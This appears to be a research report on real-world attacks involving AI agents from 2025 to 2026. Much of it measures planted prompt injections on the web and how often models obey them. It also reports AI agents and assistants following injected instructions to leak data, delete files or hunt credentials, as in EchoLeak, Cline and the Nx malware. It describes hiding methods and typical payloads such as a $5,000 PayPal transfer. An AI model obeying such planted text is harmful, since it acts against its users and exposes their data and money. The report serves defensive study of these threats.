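The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalog of flaws that it knows attackers have used, and in 2026 it added two flaws in LiteLLM. The first, CVE-2026-42208, lets attackers read, and possibly change, the gateway's database. Attackers began exploiting it in late April, days after it became public, and CISA listed it in May, according to Paganini's *U.S. CISA adds a flaw in BerriAI LiteLLM* (2026). The second, CVE-2026-42271, lets attackers run commands on the server. CISA listed it on June 8, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026). Wiz's decoys recorded attackers using this second flaw to install a miner, and Wiz notes that outside researchers have linked the ransomware group Qilin to attacks that combine it with a flaw in another program.

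Lists of exploited vulnerabilities differ in what they count as exploitation. GCVE's *CVE-2024-6587*, a page in a public vulnerability database, includes an entry from the Shadowserver Foundation that marks the older LiteLLM flaw as exploited. The evidence is attempts against honeypots, 37 of them on September 6, 2026. CISA's catalog didn't include the flaw on that date. Shadowserver's evidence doesn't show that anyone has lost data through the flaw.

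Attackers have also targeted real systems. In August, Microsoft (2026) described investigations of activity against a LiteLLM gateway, a system for searching a company's documents and a system for automating workflows. Though few, these cases matter because attacks on decoys don't establish that attackers also target systems people actually use.

### What the attackers want

Most visitors to these decoys only wanted to know what was there. Those who went further usually sought credentials and computing power, as do the intruders Mandiant describes and ordinary cryptocurrency miners. They mostly exploited weaknesses that can affect any kind of server, such as missing passwords, default passwords and flaws that let outsiders run commands.

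Attackers who break into an AI gateway can use its keys to access models that someone else pays for, and some have adapted their tools to do this. Attacks that work by persuading a model to do something were the least common and the hardest to confirm. However, model servers and gateways are mostly ordinary web software, so they attract ordinary web attacks. An agent that reads documents might attract very different attackers.

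*Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the number of AI tools exposed to the internet rose by more than 60% in nine months. Hammouchi and Lenzini's decoy received its first probes within hours of going online, without any advertising, so the accounting firm can't rely on being small or obscure. The owner can avoid most of this risk by requiring a strong password, keeping the server off the public internet, and giving the bookkeeper a private connection, but the agent would still read every invoice that strangers email to it.

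## How often are instructions planted for agents to read, and do they work?

The decoy servers didn't read email or web pages, so they couldn't detect instructions planted there. Email is mostly private, but anyone can search public web pages, and several teams have searched them for planted instructions. Their counts give some idea of how often the accounting firm's agent might encounter a hidden instruction while looking up a supplier online. One team also tested whether models obey such instructions.

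### One page in 124,000

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This portion contained 1.2 billion addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). They looked for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, built by collecting known examples and swapping in synonyms, and found 27,860 matches.

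More than half of these matches were harmless, because people who write about prompt injection use the same phrases as people who attempt it. Two reviewers sorted the matches by whether the text gave an instruction to a machine or only discussed one. They reviewed most matches in groups of near-identical text. They confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

The paper's headline totals are higher, at roughly 15,300 instructions on 11,700 pages, because the team also searched Censys and Shodan for the same phrases. Those searches found more examples of what people write, but the extra pages came from outside the 1.2 billion, so they don't belong in the rate. Including them would change the rate only slightly, to about one page in 102,000.

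The 9,676 pages are also concentrated on just 285 hosts, because a site owner who adds one line to a page template puts it on every page of the site. In the full collection, five of the ten most common wordings each appeared on only one or two hosts. How often an agent encounters these instructions therefore depends on which sites it visits, and an agent that works all day on one of these sites may encounter the same instruction hundreds of times.

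### Who writes the instructions

In most threat models, the attacker plants text on someone else's site, for example in a comment or forum post. Khodayari and colleagues found such text on 127 of the 1.2 billion pages. In the Common Crawl sample, site operators themselves had placed about 81% of the instructions, and most of the rest were in material that outsiders had posted on a platform, such as job advertisements.

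The table shows the apparent aims of all 15,387 confirmed instructions. One instruction can have several aims, so the rows add up to more than the total.

| Apparent aim | Instructions | Pages | Typical request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 7,311 | Answer with random numbers |
| Protect personal information or copyrighted work | 4,093 | 3,358 | Don't train on this page |
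| Expose bots | 3,096 | 2,356 | Include a giveaway phrase in a form |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 1,460 | Drop the current task for another |
| Improve a reputation | 1,521 | 1,257 | Write only a positive review |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 | Reveal the developer's hidden instructions |

Many of the people who plant these instructions are hardly attackers. An employer who wants to spot applications written by bots, or a blogger who doesn't want a company to train a model on their posts, isn't trying to harm an accounting firm, but their instructions could still spoil a summary that the owner relies on. Another 157 instructions, which the table lists under disruption, told the system to run damaging commands, such as deleting files or database tables. An agent with enough access could do serious harm by obeying one, whatever its author intended.

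Theft is the rarest aim in the table, though the firm's owner would fear it most. Nine of the 13 theft instructions targeted the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model, and four targeted secrets such as access keys. One of the 13 also included a request for a comic poem, so its writer may not have been entirely serious.

### What an agent would actually meet

The accountant's agent doesn't pick pages at random, so its exposure could be well above or below one in 124,000. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates among the 10,000 most popular sites and much higher rates among sites ranked below 100,000. Rates were elevated for job listing, web hosting and shopping sites, even some popular ones, and relatively low for banking and air travel sites. An agent that applies for jobs probably encounters more planted instructions than one that looks up bank charges.

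Exposure also depends on what the agent receives from each page. About 70% of the instructions were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display. Just over half were in HTTP headers, the information that a server sends ahead of the page. An agent that receives only the page's text won't see the headers, but it will see text that an author has shrunk to nothing or colored to match the background, because those tricks hide words from people but not from a program that extracts text.

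Other gaps make the count too low. The team searched for known, mostly English phrases, so it would have missed instructions that were in Portuguese, encoded, or inside an image. Common Crawl includes little from social media or from pages behind a login. A careful attacker could also show the instruction only to visitors that look like AI agents and show everyone else, including Common Crawl, a clean page. The search was more likely to catch crude attempts, so the collection probably makes planted instructions look clumsier than they are.

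Planted instructions tend to stay up for a long time. Where the Internet Archive had a copy of an affected page from a year earlier, 66% of those copies already contained a planted instruction. This doesn't show how fast the practice is growing, because the sample included only pages that had instructions in October 2025, and so missed pages whose owners had removed them by then.

### Whether models obey

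Khodayari and colleagues then picked 100 of the instructions, each with different wording, and gave the pages containing them to 13 models. Each model summarized four versions of every page: the plain text, the HTML code, the complete server response with its headers, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser builds it. The team read all 5,200 answers to see whether the model had followed the planted instruction instead of just summarizing.

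| Models | Runs | Followed the instruction | Pointed out the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (up to 8 billion parameters) | 1,200 | 50 (4.2%) | 4.8% |
| Medium | 2,000 | 12 (0.6%) | 20.7% |
| Large (at least 70 billion) | 1,200 | 14 (1.2%) | 13.8% |
| Closed (size not public) | 800 | 5 (0.6%) | 25.1% |

Overall, the models obeyed in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The 8% in the paper's abstract is the highest rate for any model group and format, from three small models that obeyed in 24 of 300 runs when reading plain text. Across all 13 models, the rate was 3.9% for plain text, 1.1% each for HTML and snapshots, and 0.2% for complete server responses. This is probably because a model can see from the code that somebody has hidden a sentence, whereas in plain text the sentence looks like any other.

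The figure for complete responses is low partly because a quarter of those runs ended in an error, usually when the page was too long for the model. Those errors don't show that the model resisted the instruction. The plain-text figure may also be too low. Extracting text normally removes headers and comments, so in some runs the model may have had no instruction to follow. In six runs, a model warned about the instruction and followed it anyway.

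Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of the danger from ordinary browsing. If one page in 124,000 contains an instruction and models obey 1.6% of them, an agent reading random pages would obey about one instruction per eight million pages. At a thousand pages a day, that is one about every 22 years, and the most likely result would be a garbled summary. The estimate is crude, partly because the test gave rare wordings the same weight as common ones.

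It also provides very little evidence about the invoice attack. The fraudster in that case sends the text directly to an agent that will read it, and he can try different wordings on his own copy of the product until one works. Most of the instructions planted on the web are fixed and seem to address any AI that happens to read them. The models in the test were only writing summaries, so Khodayari and colleagues didn't measure whether an agent with tools would send a file or make a payment.

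### Pranks, experiments and a scam

In April 2026, Google published its own search of Common Crawl, covering several monthly editions of two to three billion pages each. It first searched for known phrases, then used its Gemini model to assess the intent behind each suspicious passage and whether the passage fit the rest of the page. Finally, people checked the results.

Google found much the same mixture as Khodayari and colleagues. Some people planted instructions to change an assistant's tone as a joke, and some to add useful context to a summary. Others promoted their business or tried to keep AI systems away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number tried to steal data, and several sites carried commands to delete the reader's files. Google judged that most of the people planting instructions were individuals running experiments or pranks. It saw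 no significant use of the more advanced data-theft methods that researchers had published in 2025.

The malicious part of the collection grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no counts, so the rise could be from 25 pages to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. Common Crawl also fetches a somewhat different set of pages each month, which could account for part of the change. Google expects the number and quality of such attacks to rise, because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can now automate more of the work. The forecast seems reasonable, but it rests more on those arguments than on one three-month comparison.

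The strongest evidence of criminal intent comes from *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026 by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks. In December 2025 the group had reported a scam page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page's code contained 24 attempts to make an AI system approve it as an advertisement, using hidden text, encoded text and several languages. The scammer had an obvious motive, since approval would bring customers from the advertising platform. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this kind of attack got past a working ad checker, so the page is evidence only of a real-world attempt.

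Unit 42 describes twelve more cases. One site promoted a page imitating a betting company, and others carried instructions for agents to buy running shoes, donate money, delete a database or praise a spa. Unit 42 rates each case by the harm that would follow if an agent obeyed, so it rates a copyright notice at the foot of a personal website "critical" for including a request for a company's contact details. Google looked at similar deletion commands and thought them unlikely to succeed. The two companies largely agree about what is on these pages, but Google also considers whether the instructions are likely to work.

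Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, describes ten cases that the security company Forcepoint found on live sites. One tries to make an agent send $5,000 through PayPal. Sewani takes the exact amount and step-by-step directions as signs that the payload was ready for use in an attack, though a prankster could write those too. Another includes a request for a secret key and an instruction not to reveal a "flag", the term hacking contests use for the hidden answer to a puzzle, so that page may well be a puzzle.

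Unit 42 lists the same $5,000 site, so adding the two collections would count it twice. Sewani also argues that similar wording on different sites suggests organized tooling. Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition, with 54 wordings covering 95% of their collection, but say their data don't show coordination. The repetition could be explained just as well by people copying a line that they think is clever or that might keep scrapers away.

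Sewani implies that every case ends with an agent taking a real action, but names no victim and no agent that did so. The Forcepoint and Google reports came out in the same week, and Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* described the open web as slowly filling up with traps, though at one page in 124,000 they are still rare.

### Why 1% of prompts isn't 1% of pages

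Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) shows that detections of long malicious prompts in the security company's own monitoring rose about fivefold between March and May 2026 and approached 1% of everything observed. One percent is about 1,200 times the rate Khodayari and colleagues found, but Check Point says the two results are consistent.

The percentages measure different things. Check Point Research counts the prompts its customers' AI systems receive, while the web studies count pages. If a thousand agents read the same poisoned page, it counts once in a web scan and up to a thousand times in a security company's data. A single long prompt can also contain several web pages, an email and the output of a tool. Malicious text in a prompt may come from an outsider, a user trying to get around the model's rules, or an employee testing the defenses.

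A detection isn't a confirmed attack either. The web researchers had people check their matches, and more than half of those from Common Crawl were harmless. Check Point's figure is the rate at which its detector raised an alarm. A detector that wrongly flags one harmless prompt in every hundred would produce a rate of 1% even if nobody had attacked anything. When attacks are rare, even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than real ones.

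The fivefold rise is harder to dismiss, because a detector with a steady error rate wouldn't produce it. Detections of short prompts stayed roughly level over the same months. Check Point argues that long prompts are more typical of attacks hidden in documents and web pages, which is plausible. But it also notes that companies were giving their agents more outside material to read. If long prompts became a larger share of all prompts, detections of long ones could rise without any document becoming more dangerous. Customers who joined in April or an update to the detector could also have caused the rise.

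### EchoLeak and the missing victims

The attack most like the invented invoice is EchoLeak, the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw that the Agent Incident Registry grades as demonstrated. An outsider could email an employee instructions that sat in the inbox until the employee asked Copilot about something else. Copilot could then draw on that email, follow the instructions and leak data from the employee's files. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw and published it in June 2025, after Microsoft had fixed it.

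EchoLeak is strong evidence that the accountant's agent could be at risk, because offices used the affected product every day and the attacker needed only an email address, but it has no documented victim. The same is true of a test described by Check Point Research, in which a single calendar invitation made Perplexity's AI browser, Comet, expose a user's saved passwords.

The studies and case collections above document no case in which a real attacker planted an instruction that made somebody's agent cause a real loss. Khodayari and colleagues found 15,387 instructions, and Unit 42 and Forcepoint described 23 cases in detail, with one site in both of their lists. None of these is linked to a named victim, a stolen sum or a deleted file. Wiz saw agents run attackers' commands, but those agents were on decoys. ATT&CK's new entry for indirect prompt injection doesn't establish a loss either,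 because MITRE requires only that real adversaries have used a technique. The closest cases are a few compromises in which an injection was one step toward a poisoned software package.

That zero is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a web scan finds the planted text but doesn't show what happened to the agents that read it. If an agent obeyed one of the payment instructions, the page would not change. Only the agent's owner could discover the loss, and they might blame an unexplained $5,000 payment on a stolen card.

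Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* suggests another explanation, which is that attackers have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people works so well. It also says that most reporting on prompt injection so far has come from research and speculation instead of observed attacks. Proofpoint, an email security company, sells protection against such attacks, so it had good reason to mention a victim if it knew of one.

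### Injection tools for sale

In August 2026, news reports warned that criminals were developing tools for indirect prompt injection. One of these reports, eSecurity Planet's *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, credits Proofpoint's research from July. Tarre (2026) had covered the same research on July 30 in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*. Both articles and Proofpoint's research therefore rely on the same evidence, which one team gathered by reading closed criminal forums.

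Proofpoint saw sellers advertising subscriptions from about $150 a month. The tools put hidden instructions into four kinds of material:

- Emails, with white text on a white background.
- PDF files. Proofpoint's example looks like an ordinary confidentiality agreement, and a malware-scanning service found nothing wrong with it.
- Calendar invitations, with the instruction written into the agenda. Some calendars add an invitation before the recipient accepts it, so an assistant might read it without the user doing anything.
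- Web pages and advertisements, including the description attached to an image.

Proofpoint had examples of the tools' output, so the tools do exist. But it calls the methods "still experimental" and doubts that an agent would process the instruction in one of the PDFs, because of where the tool had put it. It reports no sales and no successful attack. On the scale from feasible to realized, a tool for sale ranks below an attempt in the wild until somebody uses it on a target.

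Criminals also buy tools that don't work very well. Check Point Research reports that the market for WormGPT and similar chatbots, which sellers promoted as AI without restrictions, grew and then shrank as buyers found them technically weak. A breach of WormGPT exposed the payment details of more than 19,000 customers. The market for injection tools could shrink for the same reason, or the tools could improve quickly, since a seller can test each new version against the same office assistants that the victims use.

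The adverts are still useful to the accounting firm because the sellers chose formats that the firm's agent reads all day, namely emails, PDFs and calendar invitations. The public web scans don't cover the firm's mail, so their rate of one page in 124,000 wouldn't change even if a criminal used one of these tools against a thousand small firms.

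## How have attackers compromised agents through software supply chains and stolen credentials?

Attacks through software packages and stolen credentials are better documented than attacks through hidden instructions, because the company whose name is on the package usually has to tell its users what happened. The victim, the vendor or an investigator has confirmed the main facts in each of the six cases below, which date from July 2025 to October 2026.

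AI played different roles in these attacks. An agent is the target if the attacker wants control of it or the data that passes through it, and the instrument if the attacker uses it to do some of the work. In other attacks, the agent, or the software that connects it to a model, merely held credentials that the attacker would have stolen from any program.

Most of the cases involve packages, ready-made pieces of software that developers download from public registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). A developer uses a token to publish a new version of a package. Anyone who steals that token can publish a version under the developer's name, and many computers will install it automatically.

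### Amazon's coding assistant

In July 2025, someone got malicious code into version 1.84.0 of Amazon Q Developer, an AI assistant that programmers can add to the code editor VS Code. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the intruder used a token with overly broad permissions to add the code to the extension's source code on GitHub. An automatic release process then published it with the next version.

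The attacker apparently wanted the assistant to do the damage. Tenable's vulnerability database entry *CVE-2025-8217* describes injected code that would try to call the Q agent when the user opened the extension. SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports that the code carried a "wiper-style" prompt, an instruction to erase things. Because the computer already had an agent that could run commands, the attacker would not have needed to write a destructive program.

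Nobody seems to have lost anything. AWS inspected the code and found that a syntax error had stopped it from working. SC Media reports more than 964,000 installs, but that figure covers the extension's whole history, and far fewer people may have had the bad version.

Security researchers reported the change to Amazon, which published its bulletin on July 23, six days after the release date SC Media gives. In the first version, AWS described an unapproved change that someone had "attempted" and said the issue had not affected end users. In the July 25 version, AWS confirmed that the malicious code had been released with the extension. Amazon had little reason to invent that, so this central part of the account is reliable. It is less certain how the intruder got the token. Someone claiming responsibility told the news site 404 Media that they had submitted a change on July 13 and received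 administrator credentials "on a silver platter", which is consistent with AWS's explanation but doesn't prove it.

### Nx and the victims' own AI tools

Nx is a set of tools for building and testing large software projects, with about six million installs a week. In *S1ngularity*, Nx's post-mortem, Strumpflohner (2025) explains that an attacker stole Nx's npm token by exploiting a flaw in the project's automated build system. On August 26, 2025, the attacker used the token to publish malicious versions of several packages, which stayed on npm for four hours.

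The malware searched each computer for passwords and keys, and also tried to get any AI coding tools it found there to help with the search. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* relates this to "living off the land", an old practice in which intruders use trusted programs that are already on the victim's computer. The AI tools were instruments, and not very good ones. Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* gives unusually detailed figures on how they performed:

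- About half the victims had at least one such tool installed, most often Claude.
- Almost a quarter of the requests to Claude ended in a refusal.
- Almost a quarter of the requests to Gemini failed because of its default limits on which folders it can use.
- In many other cases the tool searched only Nx's own folder and came back with 14 or 15 harmless files.

The AI search got data out in fewer than a quarter of cases. Wiz counted over 20,000 files taken this way, but they contained fewer than 100 of the more than 2,000 working secrets leaked in the attack, so the malware's ordinary code stole nearly all the working secrets. The attacker reworded the instructions to the AI tools at least twice during the attack, and one of the new versions led to more refusals.

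The first wave publicly leaked secrets from more than 1,700 users. In the second, the attacker used stolen GitHub tokens to expose over 6,700 private repositories belonging to at least 480 accounts, and in the third, over 500 more from a single organization. Both later waves were possible because people were slow to cancel their tokens. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub took the leaked data down, and the share fell to about 5% only after GitHub canceled tokens in bulk.

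Members of the Nx community alerted the company. Its developers could tell that the packages hadn't come from their own build system because the packages lacked npm's provenance record, a signed statement of where a package was built. The record alone doesn't protect users, because npm will install a package without one. Many victims learned of the theft late. Wiz contacted more than 50 large organizations, and the vast majority said they hadn't known they were affected.

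This is probably the best documented of the six cases, because the malware posted what it stole on the victims' public GitHub accounts, where investigators could download and count it. The total number of infections is less certain. Six million installs a week, spread evenly, is about 140,000 every four hours, and the 1,700 known victims are about 1% of that. But many people would have installed older, clean versions, and Wiz notes that the malware may have run on other computers but failed to upload anything.

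### A tool server that copied every email

Postmark is a service that sends email for businesses. In September 2025, someone with no connection to the company published a tool server on npm called postmark-mcp that let agents send email through Postmark. According to Postmark, the impostor "built trust over 15 versions" and then added a backdoor in version 1.0.16. From then on, the tool server secretly copied users' emails to an outside server.

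The accounting firm's owner had wondered about this kind of add-on attack, which didn't require the attacker to trick a model. When an agent wrote an email and sent it through the add-on, the add-on included one extra recipient. The agent counts as the target because the attacker built the add-on for agents and collected the emails they sent through it.

The attack exposed the contents of victims' mail, which for a business could include invoices, customer details and password resets. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) reports 1,643 downloads. Not every download produced a victim, since some people will have downloaded a clean version or never sent real mail.

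Koi Security found the backdoor. The Stack reports that the package disappeared from npm after Koi contacted its developer. But copies already installed would have kept working, and an agent's owner who checked the sent mail in the usual way might have seen nothing odd.

The evidence for the backdoor is good because Postmark's statement and OSV's *Malicious code in postmark-mcp (npm)* (2025), an entry in a database of flaws and malware in open-source software, agree on the version and the method. The evidence that the attacker first built trust in the package is weaker. ThaiCERT dates the first upload to September 15 and the malicious version to September 17, which leaves two days for 15 versions. If those dates are right, users probably trusted Postmark's name more than the package's history.

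The same database records malicious code in two other tool servers. OSV's *Malicious code in @postman/postman-mcp-server (npm)* (2025) reports that a worm, a program that spreads by itself, infected the tool server of the software company Postman in November 2025. The worm stole tokens and was spreading through many kinds of npm packages, so agents' use of this server was probably not the reason it was infected. OSV's *Malicious code in mcp-server-postgres (npm)* (2026) describes a June 2026 package that imitated the official tool server for the Postgres database and sent out the computer's name during installation. This could have been a thief's first step or a researcher's test of how many people fall for a misleading name. Neither record establishes that anyone suffered a loss.

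### Cline's bug-sorting agent

Cline is a coding agent that runs from the command line or inside an editor. Cline's *Postmortem* (2026) traces the attack to December 21, 2025, when the company set up a second agent to sort the bug reports on its public GitHub page. This agent ran on Claude and could run commands on the machine that handled the reports. Because anyone could file a report, an attacker could put a prompt injection in one and, from there, reach the credentials that Cline used to publish its software.

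Like the accounting firm's email agent, the bug-sorting agent read text from strangers and could act on it. It was a risk because it shared temporary storage with the system that published releases. Its own GitHub permissions were narrow, so Cline's developers might reasonably have thought it safe.

Security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on January 1, 2026. Cline did nothing until Khan went public on February 9, then removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. But someone deleted the wrong npm token. The team checked the list of active tokens and saw none, although the exposed token still worked. On February 17, an unknown party used it to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line package.

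The only change in that version was an extra installation step that added OpenClaw, the agent MITRE had investigated the week before. OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) rates the severity as low because OpenClaw is a legitimate program. The Hacker News (2026) adds that the versions of Cline that run inside editors were not affected. The low rating fits what the intruder did, but the intruder could have done much worse with the same token. Users were also left with a second agent on their computers that can act across their accounts if they set it up.

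The bad version was available for about eight hours. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* cites an estimate by the security company Socket of about 90,000 downloads a week. At that average rate, there would have been roughly 4,300 downloads in eight hours. Cline found no evidence that the attack had exposed users' data.

An automated monitor run by the security company StepSecurity flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. According to StepSecurity, someone had published it manually without a provenance record, whereas Cline's releases normally came from an automated system that supplied one. The release stayed available for eight hours despite these warning signs, but a warning from one company's monitor doesn't necessarily reach the people who can remove the package.

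Cline has confirmed that the token was exposed and that an outsider used it. How the attacker got the credentials is less certain. The AI Incident Database says only that the attacker "reportedly" used prompt injection, and Khan says he tested the flaw on a copy of Cline's project, not the real one. If the attacker did use the flaw, this is among the clearest known cases of text written for an agent leading to a compromise that reached real users.

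This appears to be one of the two responsible disclosures that Kumar and colleagues count as realized harm. It was presumably classed as a disclosure because Khan's report came first, so a search of only the registry's "in the wild" records for attacks by outsiders would miss it.

### LiteLLM's poisoned packages

Attackers have exploited flaws in exposed LiteLLM gateways, and on March 24, 2026, attackers also put two malicious versions of LiteLLM itself on PyPI. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run LiteLLM, describe in *Security Townhall Updates* how this probably happened. LiteLLM's automated build process used a security scanner called Trivy without fixing which version to use, and a compromised version ran during a build. Because every step of the process shared the same environment, the scanner could read LiteLLM's release credentials, which the attackers then used to publish the malicious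 versions.

The attackers used LiteLLM to steal credentials without fooling a model or involving an agent. LiteLLM was useful to them because it often runs on machines that hold valuable keys. Agent frameworks and tool servers may also install it in the background, so some users wouldn't have known they had it. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the malware looked for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that imitated LiteLLM's. According to an alert NHS England Digital issued to British health organizations, the code ran every time Python ran in the affected setup, whether or not anyone opened LiteLLM.

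It's unclear how many people lost credentials. A stolen key keeps working for its owner, who may not notice anything until a bill arrives. Companies that used LiteLLM's official server image weren't affected, because the image specified exact versions of its components and so didn't install the new ones.

A programming mistake exposed the attack. Trend Micro reports that the malware kept starting new copies of itself until the machine crashed, and believes the malware might otherwise still be collecting secrets unnoticed.

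LiteLLM brought in Mandiant to investigate and had an outside security team check its last 20 releases, which makes its account more credible. But its update called the incident "suspected" and said it currently understood the scanner to be the cause. LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them, but NHS England Digital puts the block at 13:38 UTC, almost three hours after the first upload. LiteLLM's advice covers anyone who installed the package up to 16:00, and a company checking whether it was exposed would be safer using that longer period.

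### The Binance theft

The largest loss by far was at Binance, the cryptocurrency exchange. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) reports that hackers used a sham job interview and a tampered piece of software to reach the computers of Binance engineers. The breach began in June 2026 and spread in September and October to the systems of developers who worked on wallets, the software that controls cryptocurrency. The thieves took the money within minutes on October 29.

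The attackers also hijacked an AI tool that Binance had built or set up for its own staff. Betz (2026) reports in *Binance details how a fake job interview led to a $6.3B crypto heist* that this tool and an employee's compromised computer allegedly made the theft possible. Security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post, in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, that the only new element was the victim's own AI tool, and that the other steps needed no AI.

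That seems right about the rest of the attack, since sham interviews are a well-known trick and criminals were tampering with software long before agents existed. But it's unclear how much the AI tool mattered. The intruder might have used it to search the company's code and documents, which could save weeks of work. Or it might have been just one more account with useful permissions, like LiteLLM's keys. A defender would monitor what people ask the tool to do in the first case and restrict what it can access in the second.

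Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews, AI Tool* (2026), which summarizes a CNBC report, puts the loss at $6.34 billion and says that Binance has replenished 98% of the affected assets. Binance could have done this with its own money rather than by recovering the assets from the thieves. The intruders had been inside for at least four months when the theft happened, so the theft itself probably revealed them.

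The account comes mainly from Binance, which published it on November 3, five days after the theft. That is a short time to investigate an intrusion of several months, and a victim has some interest in making the attackers sound patient and skilled. Press reports also disagree about the tampered software. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, calls it a developer tool, while the summary in The Straits Times calls it an advert tool. Binance's response is consistent with its account. Cabral (2026), in *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used in $6.3bn heist*, reports that the company rebuilt systems and withdrew the affected engineers' credentials.

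### Entry points compared

| Case | Entry point | Part played by AI | Known loss | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Token with too much power over the source code | Instrument, but the code failed | None | Researchers' report |
| Nx, August 2025 | Flaw in the build system, then a stolen publishing token | Instrument, with little effect | Secrets of over 1,700 users, and thousands of private repositories | Users' warnings, missing provenance record |
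| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | Impostor's tool server | Target | Copies of emails | Security company's research |
| Cline, February 2026 | Exposed publishing token, reportedly through prompt injection | Instrument at first, then a way to reach users | Unwanted software on users' computers | Automated monitoring |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Compromised security scanner, then stolen release credentials | Held the access | Credentials, for an unclear number of users | Crashing computers |
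| Binance, June to October 2026 | Sham job interview and tampered software | Instrument or holder of access | $6.34 billion | Probably the theft itself |

In four of the six cases, the attacker obtained a credential that could change or publish somebody else's software. The people who installed the resulting software were updating a program they had good reason to trust, and had not clicked a bad link or ignored a warning. Nx, Cline and LiteLLM all responded by moving toward short-lived credentials that the registry issues for a single release, leaving no permanent token to steal. Nx had publicly described this fix more than five months before an intruder used Cline's old token.

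Waiting a week before installing any new version would also have protected companies from the malicious versions of Nx, Cline and LiteLLM, which were all gone within a day. It would have helped less against postmark-mcp, where the database entry for the backdoor appeared nine days after the backdoor did. LiteLLM now plans a waiting period for the packages it depends on. However, waiting also delays fixes for flaws that attackers may already be probing. A sensible compromise might be to delay ordinary updates but install security fixes at once, although an attacker who knows about the policy could label a poisoned version as a security fix.

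Several of these attacks came to light because of mistakes. The code in Amazon Q had a syntax error, the LiteLLM malware crashed its hosts, and whoever published the bad version of Cline did so in a way that an automatic check could spot. An attacker who avoided such errors might not appear in the table. The quietest of these attacks was postmark-mcp, which worked without disturbing the user and was found only because a security company went looking.

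The victims were also mostly software developers or companies that employ them. This is surely partly because developers keep valuable credentials on their computers and often install new packages. But attacks on developers are also easier to detect, because npm and PyPI are public and security companies can inspect every new version, as StepSecurity does. Nobody can inspect the add-ons in a small firm's office assistant in the same way, so the small number of accountants in the table is weak evidence that attackers leave them alone.

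The postmark-mcp attack is the closest match for the accounting firm, whose agent also sends email through add-ons that the owner has no time to inspect. The other package attacks would be more likely to reach the firm through the company that makes its agent. The owner can't check how that company protects its publishing tokens, but can limit what a compromised update could access. For example, the owner can withhold mailbox access from a tool server that only scans receipts, and the firm's bank password from an agent that only drafts replies.

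## How do attackers use AI agents, and what does that change about the adversary to assume?

The malware in the Nx packages gained little from the AI tools it found on victims' computers. Attackers who choose and direct their own agents have had more success. These attackers matter to the accounting firm even if nobody ever attacks its email agent, because a threat model also has to state what an attacker can do, how quickly, and how cheaply.

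### What 832 banned accounts were doing

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for using its Claude models in cyberattacks. Automated safeguards and Anthropic's investigators had found the accounts. The team summarized what each account had done, identified the techniques, and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK. This produced 13,873 observations across all 14 of that version's tactics.

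| What the account used Claude for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Developing capabilities, mostly malware | 69% |
| Disguising files or code | 65% |
| Collecting data from a computer | 56% |
| Disabling or getting around security software | 55% |
| Lateral movement between systems | 6.5% |

The table covers only the work attackers gave to Claude. Someone who wrote malware with its help and then moved through a victim's network by hand would appear in the first row but not the last. So the 6.5% doesn't mean lateral movement is rare in real attacks.

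The 832 accounts are also only some of those Anthropic banned that year. The team chose accounts whose activities it knew well enough to map, which probably favors busy attackers over people banned over one bad question. The sample leaves out attackers Anthropic failed to notice, and those who used a different company's model or ran an open one. That last group may be large. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike is tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to agents. CrowdStrike analyst Eric Loui said that older open models work well enough for many of them, because the safeguards are easy to overcome.

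### A score that adds instead of multiplying

Guru and colleagues scored each account from 0 to 100 on the AI Risk Enablement Score, which has three parts. Up to 35 points are for threat, which covers how clear the person's intent was, how skilled they seemed and how they tried to avoid detection. Up to 35 more are for vulnerability, their term for how far the model could help with the harm and how much of the work the product could automate. The last 30 are for actual or potential impact.

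Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors. Suppose someone has used Claude to write working malware, but investigators know of no victim. If the account gets 25 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact, adding gives 55 and multiplying gives zero. Anthropic wants to notice this person before there is a victim, so addition suits its purpose. But Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures how concerning a case is and doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

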